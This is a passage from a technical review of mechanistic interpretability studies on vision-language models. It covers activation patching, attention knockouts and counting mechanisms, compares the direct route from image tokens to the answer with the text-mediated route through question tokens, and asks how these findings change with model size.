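Suppose "five" has a probability of 0.02 in the three-dot run, 0.62 after the patch and 0.92 in the five-dot run. The score is $(0.62 - 0.02)/(0.92 - 0.02) = 0.67$, so the patch produced two thirds of the difference between the two unpatched runs.

Some scores follow from the model's equations, so they are useful for checking the code. Patching the question tokens before the first layer must give 0, because the words are the same in both runs. Patching all the image tokens there should give 1, because nothing else differs. Patching the last position after the final layer must also give 1, because the output formula uses only that state. Qwen3-VL can fail the second check even with correct code because, as Che and colleagues explain, it also adds features from the image encoder in the first three layers. A patch before the first layer therefore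 leaves part of the three-dot picture in place.

Patching at the layers in between shows which route the model uses. If it uses the direct route, patching the image tokens changes the answer to "five" until fairly late in the network, patching the last position does so from then on, and patching the question tokens never does. If it uses the text-mediated route, patching the question tokens changes the answer at some middle layers.

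A restoration score computed from probabilities can understate a partial effect. Suppose the log odds of "five" against "three" are $-8$ in the three-dot run and $+8$ in the five-dot run. A patch that raises them from $-8$ to $-4$ closes a quarter of the gap between the runs, but the probability of "five" rises only from 0.0003 to 0.018, for a restoration score of 0.02. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which patches between pictures of bar charts, avoids this by using differences in log probability in the formula. It also adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, since a value read from a chart may be several tokens long.

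Salazar and colleagues clip their scores to the range from 0 to 1, while the chart study leaves its scores unclipped. Clipping hides patches that make "five" less likely. It also turns noise into a small positive effect. If the true score is 0 and noise moves the measured score up or down by 0.1 equally often, the clipped scores average 0.05.

### Another picture or noise

A researcher can also patch between a normal picture and random noise. The model runs on the noise image, and the researcher inserts hidden states from the three-dot run to see whether the model answers "three" again.

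Patching hidden states into a run on a noise image is an easier test to pass than patching between two pictures of dots. When both pictures show dots, the patched positions hold one count, but the rest of the model can still get the other from the picture it received, so the answer changes only if the patched states outweigh that competing count. A noise image supplies no competing count. The patch also restores everything else that the noise removed, such as the fact that the picture shows dots at all. A high score with a noise image therefore shows that the patched states are enough to produce the answer, but the model may not normally rely on them.

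### Why blocking and patching can disagree

The two routes from the image to the answer look like this:

```
                      direct route
  image tokens ------------------------> last position ---> answer
       |                                       ^
       |                                       |
       +---------> question tokens ------------+
                 text-mediated route
```

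Suppose both the image tokens and the question tokens hold the count "three". In model A, the last position gives 75 percent of its attention to the image tokens and 25 percent to the question tokens. In model B, these shares are reversed. The answer is the count with the larger share.

| | No change | Last ← image blocked | Five-dot states at the question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | three | three | three |
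| Model B | three | three | five |

Blocking attention from the last token to the image tokens leaves both models correct, because the softmax rescales the remaining attention so that all of it goes to the question tokens. This knockout shows that neither model needs the direct route from the image for this answer, but it can't show that model A normally relies on that route. Patching distinguishes the models because the direct route and the route through the question tokens then carry conflicting information.

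Patching can also miss a contribution that the other route outweighs. In the example, the question tokens supply a quarter of the evidence in model A, but patching them never changes its answer.

### Recognition, relations and locations

Salazar and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B on three tasks: naming an object (recognition), saying where one object is relative to another (spatial relations), and saying where an object is in the picture (localization). For each task, they made 400 pictures of coloured shapes on a 3 by 3 grid. They also collected natural pictures, mostly photographs, from existing datasets, with 146 for recognition, 1,846 for spatial relations and 3,407 for localization.

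The drawn pairs differ only in the shape, position or relation that the question is about. The researchers made some of the natural pairs by mirroring images whose answer was "left" or "right", which reverses the answer. For natural recognition, they paired photographs that share a question, usually "What is the person holding?", but show different objects. They kept only pairs in which the model answered correctly for both pictures.

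They then replaced the hidden states of the question tokens in every layer with those computed for the other image, so that the question tokens and the image tokens supported different answers. The table shows whether the model's answer matched the question tokens or the image tokens.

| Task | Pictures | Pairs | Followed question tokens | Followed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawn | 200 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
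| Recognition | Natural | 61 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Relations | Drawn | 200 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Relations | Natural | 959 | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Localization | Drawn | 200 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Localization | Natural | 1,770 | 89.9% | 10.1% |

The researchers conclude that recognition uses the direct route and that spatial relations use the text-mediated route. Most of these differences are far too large to be due to chance. For natural recognition, 2 of 61 answers followed the question tokens, and even with this small sample, the 95 percent Wilson interval for that share is 1 to 11 percent.

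Patching one layer at a time gave the same result. For recognition, patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer. For relations, the information was first in the image tokens, then in the question tokens and finally at the last position. Patching three neighbouring layers together did not change this pattern. The answers of the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL also followed the same source in all six rows, although the 8-billion version's answers followed the question tokens for only 79.5 percent of the drawn relations.

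For localization, the route depended on whether the picture was a natural scene or a drawing. Salazar and colleagues suggest that a natural scene contains other objects, so the model first has to find the one named in the question. A drawn localization picture has only one shape, so the model can say where it is without using its name. This would also explain the difference between the other two tasks, because a question about the relation between a star and a circle can't be answered without matching both names to the picture. The words that name the objects come after the image tokens, so the model can do this matching at the positions of those words. A researcher could test the explanation directly by adding a second shape to the drawn localization pictures and checking whether the route changes.

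Rephrasing a question, for example from "Where is the star in the image?" to "Where is the star located in the image?", did not change the main route for any task. But in recognition, ending the prompt with a list of allowed answers made patching the question tokens effective at several layers. Perhaps the word "circle" in the list picks up information about whether the image contains a circle, and information about which option matched then moves to the last position. Listing the answers did not change the main route for relations or localization.

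This helps explain why the earlier knockout studies disagreed about the route. Zhang and colleagues, whose results pointed to the text-mediated route, often included the possible answers in the question, while Neo and colleagues, who found evidence for the direct route, did not.

### Removing the route a model normally uses

Salazar and colleagues also ran three knockouts, each closing one connection in all layers. In a separate experiment, they gave the model a noise image and inserted the question-token states from its run on the original picture. They did this only for pictures the model had answered correctly about. The knockout columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points, and the last column shows accuracy with the noise image.

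| Task | Pictures | Last ← image | Question ← image | Last ← question | Noise image, question tokens patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0% of 400 |
| Recognition | Natural | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 | 81.9% of 144 |
| Relations | Drawn | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 | 100.0% of 400 |
| Relations | Natural | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 | 94.9% of 1,361 |
| Localization | Drawn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0% of 400 |
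| Localization | Natural | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 | 95.8% of 1,897 |

In the recognition task, the question tokens contain the answer, but they determine the model's output only when the image provides no better information. Patching between two pictures showed that the output follows the image rather than the question tokens, although the model doesn't need the last position to read the image. With a noise image, the model can name the object from the question tokens alone. Model A in the example above behaves this way. Salazar and colleagues call the text-mediated route a fallback and warn that an experiment that disables the normal route may study the fallback instead.

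On drawn relations, the model's answer normally follows the question tokens. But when those tokens couldn't read the image at all, the model still answered 89.5 percent of the questions correctly, so the visual information must have reached the last position another way.

On drawn localization, the result depends heavily on the measure. With the noise image and patched question tokens, accuracy was 100 percent, but the restoration score was only 0.08. Accuracy compares only the four allowed answers ("top", "bottom", "left" and "right"), while the restoration score uses the probability of the correct word, which was low. The model's most likely word was "center" for 399 of the 400 pictures. Even with the original pictures, "center" was the most likely word for 184 of the 400, so the model's perfect accuracy on this task depends on excluding that word.

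Researchers had already found this kind of compensation in text-only models. When they switched off attention heads that matter for a task, other heads partly took over. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023. Performance usually still suffered in those models, whereas blocking last ← image in Qwen3-VL-4B lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points on any of the tasks.

The same problem affects the search for important heads. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked models to name the main object in a photograph and cut off one head at a time from the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5 percent of the change in the answer's score in 80 percent of cases. They therefore cut off many random sets of heads and fitted a linear model:

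$$\hat\pi(z) = z^\top\theta + b$$

Here $z$ has a 1 for each intact head and a 0 for each disabled one, $\hat\pi$ is the predicted score of the correct answer, and each entry of $\theta$ estimates the contribution of one head. Across ten models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, this formula explained over 77 percent of the variation in the score on average. Suppressing the answer required disabling many more heads than were sufficient to produce it, which suggests that the models have many spare heads.

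### A path through the prompt template

Most prompts have a few fixed tokens between the user's question and the reply, such as a label for the assistant's turn. In "Question: How many dots? Answer:", the word "Answer" is one of these template tokens. Salazar and colleagues neither patched these tokens nor blocked their attention, so information could pass through them in every experiment, and the two-route diagram omits this path.

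The knockout table suggests that this path matters. On natural relations, stopping the question tokens from attending to the image lowered the score by 34.9 points, while stopping the last position from attending to the question tokens lowered it by only 1.5. If the question tokens passed visual information only to the last position, both knockouts would block the same route and should lower the score by about the same amount. Salazar and colleagues mention that the template tokens may carry the information, or that the model may switch to the direct route.

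Template tokens can attend to both the image and the question. After a knockout of last ← image, visual information could therefore go from the image to the word "Answer" and then to the colon, without entering the question. The knockouts don't prove that the text-mediated route took over, although the noise-image results show that it could have. The normal route for recognition may also run through the template, since patching the question tokens would have no effect in that case either. Kim and colleagues found that question information reaches the role label "ASSISTANT" and the final colon first, and that image information reaches them afterwards. Blocking attention to the image from both the template tokens and the last position would directly test whether visual information travels through the template.

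LLaVA-1.5-7B's results are harder to explain. Salazar and colleagues describe its patching results as following the same pattern as Qwen's, except that drawn localization was text-mediated, which would make recognition direct. But blocking question ← image lowered its accuracy on drawn recognition from 100 to 24.5 percent, the same as without the picture, while blocking last ← image lowered it by only half a point. If LLaVA normally reads the shape straight from the image tokens, something about the knockout must prevent it from doing so. Perhaps the question tokens also carry the information that there is a picture to describe. In any case, LLaVA did not switch routes as easily as Qwen.

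### Patching the number of dots

Che and colleagues applied activation patching to counting. They made 100 pairs of dot pictures, such as one with three dots and one with five, with the shared dots in the same positions, and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer with only a number. They measured the overwrite rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes to the other picture's count. They patched one layer at a time in six groups of tokens, including the image tokens, the user's instruction and the last prompt token.

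Before layer 15, patching the image tokens had a strong and stable effect. From layer 15 on, that effect fell sharply, and the effect of patching the last prompt token rose to a peak at layer 23. Patching the user's instruction had a negligible effect at every layer. Che and colleagues place the shift from the image tokens to the last token in layers 15 to 22. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same pattern.

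*Getting to the Point* (2026) also found two stages in counting models. Replacing the image-token states changed the count in early layers but not in the final layers. This result alone fits either route, because the image tokens lose their influence once the information has moved elsewhere. Che and colleagues' experiment is informative about the route because the instruction tokens had a negligible effect.

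LLaVA-1.5-7B was an exception. In later layers, patching its image tokens stopped having an effect, but patching the last prompt token had no effect there either. Che and colleagues suggest that the model never properly learned to move the count to that position. However, the model predicts the first token of its reply from the final state at that position, so if that token were the number, patching the state would have to change it. LLaVA may have produced another token, such as a space, before the digit.

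To find the heads responsible in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Che and colleagues patched the output of each of its 784 heads and measured the change in the score difference between the two answers. They counted a head as important if the change exceeded 0.05, which gave 43 heads, or 5.5 percent.

The most important heads fit the handover from middle to later layers well. One head in layer 18 had an importance of 0.52 and gave 94 percent of its attention to the image. A head in layer 26 had the highest importance, 0.80, but gave the image only 3 percent of its attention. A version of the logit lens for single heads showed that the correct number was the top word in the layer 26 head's output 55 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that heads in the middle layers fetch the count from the image and later heads turn it into an answer.

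The total of 43 is less certain. It comes from applying a fixed threshold to all 784 heads on one set of pairs, without a fresh set to confirm the selection. It also fits poorly with the paper's ranking, in which the twentieth head has an importance of 0.054. For 43 heads to exceed 0.05, another 23 would have to fall between 0.050 and 0.054. The ranking's caption refers to ablation rather than patching, so the total and the ranking may come from different measurements.

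### Reading a running count with CountScope

*Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) uses patching to find which image tokens carry the count. Its tool, CountScope, starts with a simple input containing a placeholder object and a question about how many objects there are. The researcher copies the states from one region of another picture into the placeholder, and the model's answer shows what count those states carry. This requires no probe training, because the model itself decodes the states.

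Before using the tool, Hasani and colleagues swapped all the image states or all the question states between pictures with different counts. They scored the results with a measure called causal influence. For a patch from five dots into three, it is

$$\text{CI} = \tfrac12\Big[\big(P^{*}(\text{five}) - P(\text{five})\big) + \big(P(\text{three}) - P^{*}(\text{three})\big)\Big]$$

where $P^{*}$ is the probability after the patch. If "five" rises from 0.02 to 0.62 and "three" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, CI is 0.60. Unlike the restoration score, it isn't divided by the largest possible change, so it stays lower for a model that is unsure of its answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, swapping the image states gave 0.57 and swapping the question states gave 0.03.

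*Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* also reports setting states to zero instead of swapping them. According to its supplement, zeroing the image states lowered the probability of the correct count by 0.95 for one object, 0.45 for nine, and 0.73 on average. Zeroing the prompt states lowered it by only 0.05 on average. This small effect is surprising because the model needs information from the question to produce a number at the last position, so some other tokens must still have supplied it. Swapping gives better evidence because both runs have the same question.

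CountScope then gave different numbers for different objects in the same picture. In pictures of five objects, the region around the first object most often produced "one", the second "two", and so on, in the order of the image tokens from top left to bottom right. The fourth object was an exception, with "five" as the most likely answer. The probability of the matching number ranged from 0.34 to 0.76. The pattern was weaker in photographs, where the average probability was 0.38 for the matching number and 0.15 for each of the others. The total was usually strongest near the last object, but empty background often carried it too. The image encoder can put it there because it combines information from different patches.

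Hasani and colleagues propose that the model keeps a running count across the image tokens. They tested this by copying the states of the last $k$ objects in one picture into the first $k$ objects of another. If the count simply continues, the answer should be

$$N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k$$

Copying the last dot of a five-dot picture into the first dot of a three-dot picture should therefore make the model answer seven. With one object copied, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the predicted number an average probability of 0.24 and the original answer 0.56. With three objects copied, the predicted number had 0.54 and the original answer 0.27. The hypothesis therefore describes part of the model's behaviour, and it fits better when more objects are copied.

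When they instead copied the last $k$ objects into the last $k$ positions of the other picture, the answer tended to be the larger of $N_{\text{source}}$ and $N_{\text{target}} - k$. For example, copying the last dot of a three-dot picture into a five-dot picture tends to give four. The researchers infer that the model searches the whole image for the highest running count. This prediction did better, with a probability of 0.64 for one copied object and 0.83 for three.

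Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts poorly, so it is a weak basis for this account. With the question after the image, it was right on only 31 to 42 percent of the pictures with one kind of object, compared with 92 to 94 percent for InternVL3.5. These percentages are consistent with a set of just 36 pictures. Zeroing lowered the probability of the correct count by 0.73 on average, so that probability must have averaged at least 0.73 beforehand, and the pictures used for zeroing must have been easier or preselected. Both copying experiments also worked in InternVL3.5, so the running count isn't limited to a model that usually counts wrong.

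### Which route does counting take?

For plain dots and shapes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the evidence favours the direct route, which may still pass through the template tokens. Che and colleagues and Hasani and colleagues used different pictures and measures, and both found that patching the question tokens has almost no effect. The timing is also consistent with this route. Hasani and colleagues could read counts from one to nine from the object states between about layers 5 and 16, with larger counts appearing later, and Che and colleagues saw the count begin to move to the last position at layer 15.

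The result may not extend to every counting question. Osaka and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects of a given colour, and their knockouts pointed to the text-mediated route. They used a larger model and a different method, but the task also differed. Counting every dot in a picture resembles recognition, because the image tokens can hold the total before the model has processed the question. Counting only the green objects is more like a question about relations, because the model has to match a word to some of the objects. Salazar and colleagues did not test counting, so this distinction is a prediction from their other tasks.

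The dot pictures make it easy to test whether having to select certain objects determines the route visual information takes to the answer. If red dots are added, the model must select the black dots to answer "How many black dots?" but not to answer "How many dots?" The two images in each pair would differ by one black dot, and the researcher would patch the image tokens, the question tokens, the template tokens and the last position separately. If selection determines the route, patching the question tokens should change the answer only when the question names a colour. A second version of each prompt could list the possible numbers, since listing answers changed the route in recognition.

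### What patched pairs leave out

Patching all the question tokens together doesn't show which of them holds the information, or which attention heads and feed-forward networks put it there. Salazar and colleagues leave this to future work. The head analysis by Che and colleagues goes further, but they say isolating a complete circuit is intractable in models this large, partly because of backup heads.

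The answers in these experiments are mostly single words. To test slightly longer answers, Salazar and colleagues started the reply with words such as "The star is located at the" and patched those words along with the question tokens. The main route stayed the same in all six cases. This test covers the end of a short sentence but not a reply in which the model first describes what it sees.

Keeping only correctly answered pairs can also limit which questions the results cover. Selection removed few of the mirrored pictures for Qwen3-VL-4B, which answered both versions correctly in about 97 percent of relation pairs and 93 percent of localization pairs. But these pairs cover only "left" and "right". On the full set of natural localization questions, which includes answers such as "top" and "bottom", the model's accuracy was 55.7 percent, so the experiment provides little evidence about the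 questions it often got wrong. LLaVA-1.5-7B got only 28.5 percent of the drawn relations right, which is close to chance. When accuracy is that low, some of the selected pairs are lucky guesses.

Patching requires the model to give different answers for the two images, but the answers don't have to be correct. If a model answers "three" for an image of three dots and "six" for an image of seven, a researcher can insert hidden states from the seven-dot run into the three-dot run and see which positions change the answer to "six". This traces how a wrong count reaches the answer, which can't be done with pairs of images that the model counts correctly.

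## What changes in smaller models

Most of the experiments on attention and hidden states used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Models with 2 billion or fewer have the same kinds of parts, but the parts are much smaller. The language model in Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, while the one in the 256-million-parameter SmolVLM has 30 layers and hidden states of 576 numbers.

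A finding about a larger model may not hold for a smaller one, either because the smaller model lacks the ability in question or because it has the ability but moves the information differently. There is much more evidence about the first possibility.

### Shrinking the language model

In *Downscaling Intelligence*, Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) trained four vision-language models whose language models had 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. All four started from the same image encoder and used the same training data. They were trained first on 574,000 single-image examples, then on a mixture that included 309,000 multi-image examples. The data covered every task in the evaluation.

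Most scores fell only modestly from the largest model to the smallest. The large drops were in grounding, where the model locates an object from a description (down 48 percent), and in judging which pictures look alike (down 38 percent on the NIGHTS dataset). Scores on science questions, which depend on knowledge from text, fell much less. This is surprising because the researchers had shrunk the part of the model that learned from text.

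Endo and Yeung-Levy then compared each task's loss with its image contribution, measured by a blind test of the largest model. The loss rose roughly linearly with the image contribution. The exception was ImageNet, where the model names the main object in a photograph. Blind accuracy was near zero, but the smallest model did very well with the image. They attribute this to the task being simple and making up a large share of the training data.

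Part of the straight line follows from the arithmetic. With $A_8$ and $A_{0.6}$ for the accuracy of the largest and smallest models, and $B_8$ for the largest model's blind accuracy, the two quantities are

$$\text{loss} = A_8 - A_{0.6}, \qquad \text{image contribution} = A_8 - B_8$$

The loss and the image contribution both contain $A_8$, so they tend to rise together. If the smallest model with the image does at least as well as the largest one without it, the loss can't exceed the image contribution, so tasks that need the image little can lose only a little. Most of the tasks that need the image a lot did lose a lot, which is more informative because ImageNet shows that such tasks can lose little.

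### Separating perception from reasoning

A small model could do badly on visual tasks because it perceives less or because it reasons poorly about what it perceives. To separate these causes, Endo and Yeung-Levy had a vision-language model describe the picture and a text-only language model answer the question from the description. The vision-language model received only a hint about what to look for, not the question itself. For "What is the value of the smallest bar?", the hint would be to observe the heights and values of all the bars. The same 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the hints, so they didn't vary with the size of the models under test.

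Shrinking the describing model from 8 to 0.6 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 15 points on tasks from the training data and by 7 points on MMStar, an outside benchmark. Shrinking the answering model lowered accuracy about as much. The describing model's size made little difference on MMStar's mathematics questions, but it mattered at least as much as the answering model's size even on the logical reasoning questions. Shrinking the describing model also lowered MMStar accuracy in two other model families, by 4.3 points when InternVL2.5 went from 8 to 2 billion parameters and by 5.3 points when Gemma 3 went from 12 to 4 billion.

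The researchers conclude that perception itself gets worse. But the describing model also has to choose what to mention and put it into words, so a model that perceives well and writes poor descriptions would get a low score too. Their results for the 0.6-billion model show how much this matters:

| Questions | 0.6B model answers alone | 0.6B model describes, 4B model answers |
|---|---|---|
| OCR-VQA (book covers) | 41.1% | 71.8% |
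| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 71.3% | 50.7% |
| ScienceQA | 67.9% | 63.0% |
| VQAv2 | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| GQA | 69.5% | 62.3% |
| VizWiz | 74.5% | 72.3% |

On five of the six sets, the small model did better answering alone than when a model almost seven times its size answered from its descriptions. Those descriptions must have left out information that the small model could use when answering directly. On book covers, the larger model answered 71.8 percent of the questions correctly from the small model's descriptions, but the small model answered only 41.1 percent itself, so its failure there came after perception.

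Even a better describing model can lose some information. In one of the paper's examples, three people are playing guitar. The description includes two guitarists and a third musician "playing an instrument", so the answering model outputs "two".

Training can recover part of the loss without a larger model. Endo and Yeung-Levy first trained the describing models on 950,000 captions, then on 382,000 descriptions written to cover details relevant to particular questions. The second step raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's score from 77.6 to 82.8 percent on the training tasks and from 40.4 to 44.0 percent on MMStar. They argue that ordinary training teaches many ways of extracting visual information, and that a small model can learn only some of them. The improvement fits this explanation, but Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the descriptions, so the small models may simply have benefited from a stronger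 teacher.

### Why the language part can limit vision

Two language models can receive identical vectors from an image encoder but differ in what they can do with them. In a standard design, the encoder processes each picture without the question, so the language model has to identify "the cup behind the laptop" by matching the words to the image tokens. When the task is to choose which of two pictures looks more like a third, the encoder usually processes each picture separately and the language model compares them.

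This may explain the pattern of losses. Grounding and similarity tasks rely on the language model for much of the visual processing. Naming the main object in a photograph relies on it less, because the encoder's vectors may already make the object easy to identify. Counting every dot could fall in between, since the encoder may do part of this processing but the language model still has to produce the number.

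The experiment doesn't fully isolate the language model, though. Endo and Yeung-Levy describe the visual representations as fixed across sizes, but their training adjusted all parameters, including the encoder's, so the four encoders no longer matched by the end. Repeating the experiment with a frozen encoder would show whether this matters. Training the same kind of probe on each model's encoder output would take less compute. If the probes recovered the count equally well in all four models, the loss would have to arise after the encoder.

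### Blocking the image in the middle of an answer

Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, blocked attention in LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion. They paired 938 photographs of fruit with unrelated maths puzzles and asked for both answers in a fixed form, with "The fruit in the image is" and a name first, then a sentence giving the puzzle's solution. In all four models, attention to the image peaked when the model produced the fruit's name. Attention to the instructions rose when the model switched tasks, and blocking it at that point made the two models tested this way stop after naming the fruit.

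The main experiment blocked the image for one step, right after the word "is". No later position could read the image during that step, so the text couldn't pass on visual information either. All four models named about 65 percent of the fruits correctly without the block. Blocking the image while they wrote the opening words did no harm, so access to it mattered mainly when they named the fruit. The table shows what they wrote after the block at "is", calculated from the paper's counts of 927 answers per model.

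| Model | Right fruit | Wrong fruit | Word from the puzzle | Denial | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 31% | 11% | 46% | 1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 15% | 71% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55% | 22% | 3% | 14% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% | 9% | 5% | 44% | 3% |

The smallest model most often took a noun from the maths puzzle and wrote, for example, that the fruit in the image was "cats" or "money". The paper's text gives a rate of 50 to 60 percent for this leakage, somewhat above the paper's own counts. The larger LLaVA model relied on its language prior and answered "banana" for 62 percent of the pictures, though only 8 percent showed bananas. Qwen2.5-VL-7B often wrote that the question was not applicable or that there was no image.

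Both Qwen models also sometimes recovered, with answers such as "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges". This differs from the rerouting that Salazar and colleagues found, because the block lasted only one step and the model could read the image again for the next word. Such answers are hard to score, which may be why the paper's reported accuracy for the Qwen models (37.3 and 28.5 percent) is lower than the share of correct fruits in its counts.

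Gupta and colleagues attribute some of the correct answers to language priors, but priors can't account for most of the smallest model's correct answers. It wrote "strawberry" 69 times, and all 69 pictures showed strawberries. A model answering from its prior would have written "strawberry" for other fruits too. The model probably answered correctly because the block applied only to the word right after "is". If it wrote "a" there, it could use the image again when it named the fruit.

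The results are also weak evidence about size. Leakage was much more common in the smaller LLaVA model than in the larger one, but slightly less common in the smaller Qwen model. Gupta and colleagues report recovery only for Qwen, in both sizes, so recovery may come from how Qwen was trained rather than from greater ability. They say they can't easily attribute such differences to architecture or training.

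A second, narrower version of the block cut off only the position producing the fruit's name. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 46.7 percent with this block and 28.5 percent with the full one, so other positions were passing on visual information. These must have been the template tokens, the opening words of the answer, or both, because the question came before the image in Qwen's prompts and the causal mask kept it from attending to the image. The 0.5-billion model was less accurate with the narrower block than with the full one (6.4 against 31.1 percent), apparently because the narrower block caused more leakage and denial. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which route visual information normally takes in that model.

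The same study also tested raising attention to the image. Models had to state how two objects were arranged in an image and how a conflicting caption described their arrangement. Boosting attention to the image or the caption only at the word where each was needed raised the share of fully correct answers from 21.3 to 49.8 percent for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 50.7 to 53.4 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Boosting attention to the image throughout the answer lowered the share for both models. Gupta and colleagues report no such results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

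### Reading text in pictures at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, studied how models read signs and labels in photographs. They painted over the text in 315 photographs and subtracted the hidden states for each altered picture from those for the original. Principal component analysis then gave them the directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ in which these differences varied most. To test a layer, they removed the first $N$ directions from the hidden state $h$ at every position:

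$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{N} (h \cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

If the model then reads less accurately, the later layers were using something along those directions. As a control, the researchers painted over areas without text and repeated the procedure. Removing the resulting directions lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers, removal did the most damage in layers 16 to 20. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it did the most damage around layer 17. In the 2-billion-parameter version, which has 28 layers, the sensitive region was layers 8 to 15, with another peak at layers 25 and 26. Steinberg and Gal suggest that larger models develop more concentrated circuits for reading text.

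Three models are weak evidence for such a trend, and the most sensitive layer can change with the pictures. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it was layer 18, 30 or 4, depending on the dataset. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it was layer 26 on all three datasets. Layer 26 is so close to the output that removing the directions there may have stopped the model from writing the words rather than from reading them.

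The side effects don't vary consistently with model size either. Removing the text directions lowered the 2-billion model's scores by 6 points on both spatial and general questions. The 4-billion model lost 2 points on spatial questions and gained 1 on general ones. The 8-billion model lost 14 points on general questions, which doesn't fit the idea that larger models keep their abilities more separate, although the 4-billion model's results do. Counting improved in all three models, by 2.9 to 5.6 points, and the researchers think that reading text may interfere with counting. The size of the counting gain is uncertain because the paper's tables give both 4.8 and 0.2 points for the same change to layer 19 of the 4-billion model.

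The method changes every position at once, so it can show at what depth a model uses information about text, but not whether that information takes the direct route or the text-mediated one.

### Do the routes stay the same?

The best evidence on how routes vary with model size comes from the patching experiments by Salazar and colleagues, who found the same main routes in Qwen3-VL with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. How strongly the models preferred a route didn't rise or fall steadily with size, so there is no trend to extrapolate to smaller models. For natural localization, for example, the share of answers that followed the question tokens was 89.9, 85.1 and 94.1 percent, respectively.

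InternVL3.5-4B used the same routes as Qwen3-VL-4B, a model of the same size, but compensated less well when one was blocked. Stopping the question tokens from reading the image lowered InternVL's accuracy on drawn relations by 37.0 points and Qwen's by 10.5.

Salazar and colleagues tested no models below 4 billion parameters, and the knockout studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Neo and colleagues tested none below 7 billion. Kim and colleagues included models as small as 1 billion, but they estimated the contributions of attention heads without comparing the two routes. Gupta and colleagues tested models as small as 0.5 billion but didn't separate the routes. None of these studies shows which route a model below 2 billion parameters normally uses.

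### A format failure that looks like blindness

Small models can also fail a visual test because of how they phrase their answers. *mini-LLaVA*, a self-published report by the developer arnav-tyagii, describes one such model, which joins a frozen image encoder to a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. On 2,000 questions from VQAv2, it scored 57.79 when the prompt ended with "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." and 0.00 without that sentence.

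VQAv2's official scoring compares the model's whole answer with short answers that people gave, so "There are three dots" gets no credit if they wrote "3". Without the instruction, this model would score zero with the image and presumably zero without it. A blind test would therefore show no contribution from the image, as if the model couldn't use the picture at all. With the instruction, it scored 44.11 on questions that ask for a number.

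The instruction can affect whether the model's answer depends on the picture, as well as how the answer is worded. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture, the model without the instruction answered "yes" 99.9 percent of the time and was right half the time. With the instruction, accuracy was between 74 and 77 percent. "Yes" was already a valid format, so a change in format doesn't explain the improvement.

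This is one developer's evaluation of one model, but it is another reason to read the raw answers and to ask the model for only a number. The researcher can also compare the probabilities of the digits at the last position for different pictures. If those probabilities change with the picture while the score stays at zero, the image is influencing the model but the scoring fails to detect this.

### What small models make possible

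Researchers have full access to the hidden states and connections of small open models, which also need little hardware. Steinberg and Gal report that running one picture through their models takes about 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, and arnav-tyagii trained and tested mini-LLaVA on a laptop with 4 gigabytes.

A researcher can also test every location instead of a selection. In the 256-million-parameter SmolVLM, a dot picture takes up 64 image positions and the language model has 30 layers, so patching each position after each layer requires 1,920 runs per pair of pictures. With that many tests, some effects will appear by chance, so the strongest ones need checking on new pictures.

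The greatest advantage of a small model is that it can be trained several times. Mini-LLaVA's developer released two versions that used different data in the second stage of training. The version trained only on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images, scored 0.00 on VQAv2 even when instructed to be brief, while the version trained on mixed data scored 57.79. The encoder was frozen in both, so it can't explain the difference.

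The same approach could provide controls for probes and patching. One copy of a model would train on counting questions with pictures and matching answers, and another on the same pictures with the answers shuffled. Like the untrained-model baseline, the second copy would show how much of a probe's score does not depend on learning to count. Training each copy from several random starting points would also show whether the route visual information takes varies between runs.

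## What answers alone reveal about mechanism

Answers from small models are easy to collect, but they can show which route visual information takes only if the possible mechanisms would sometimes give different answers.

### When more questions don't help

Suppose mechanisms A and B assign the same probability to every answer for every input $x$ that a researcher tests. After $N$ questions with answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the evidence for A over B is the likelihood ratio

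$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P_A(a_i \mid x_i)}{P_B(a_i \mid x_i)} = 1$$

Every factor is 1, so the product is 1 no matter how many questions the researcher asks. The test therefore leaves the researcher's odds on A unchanged.

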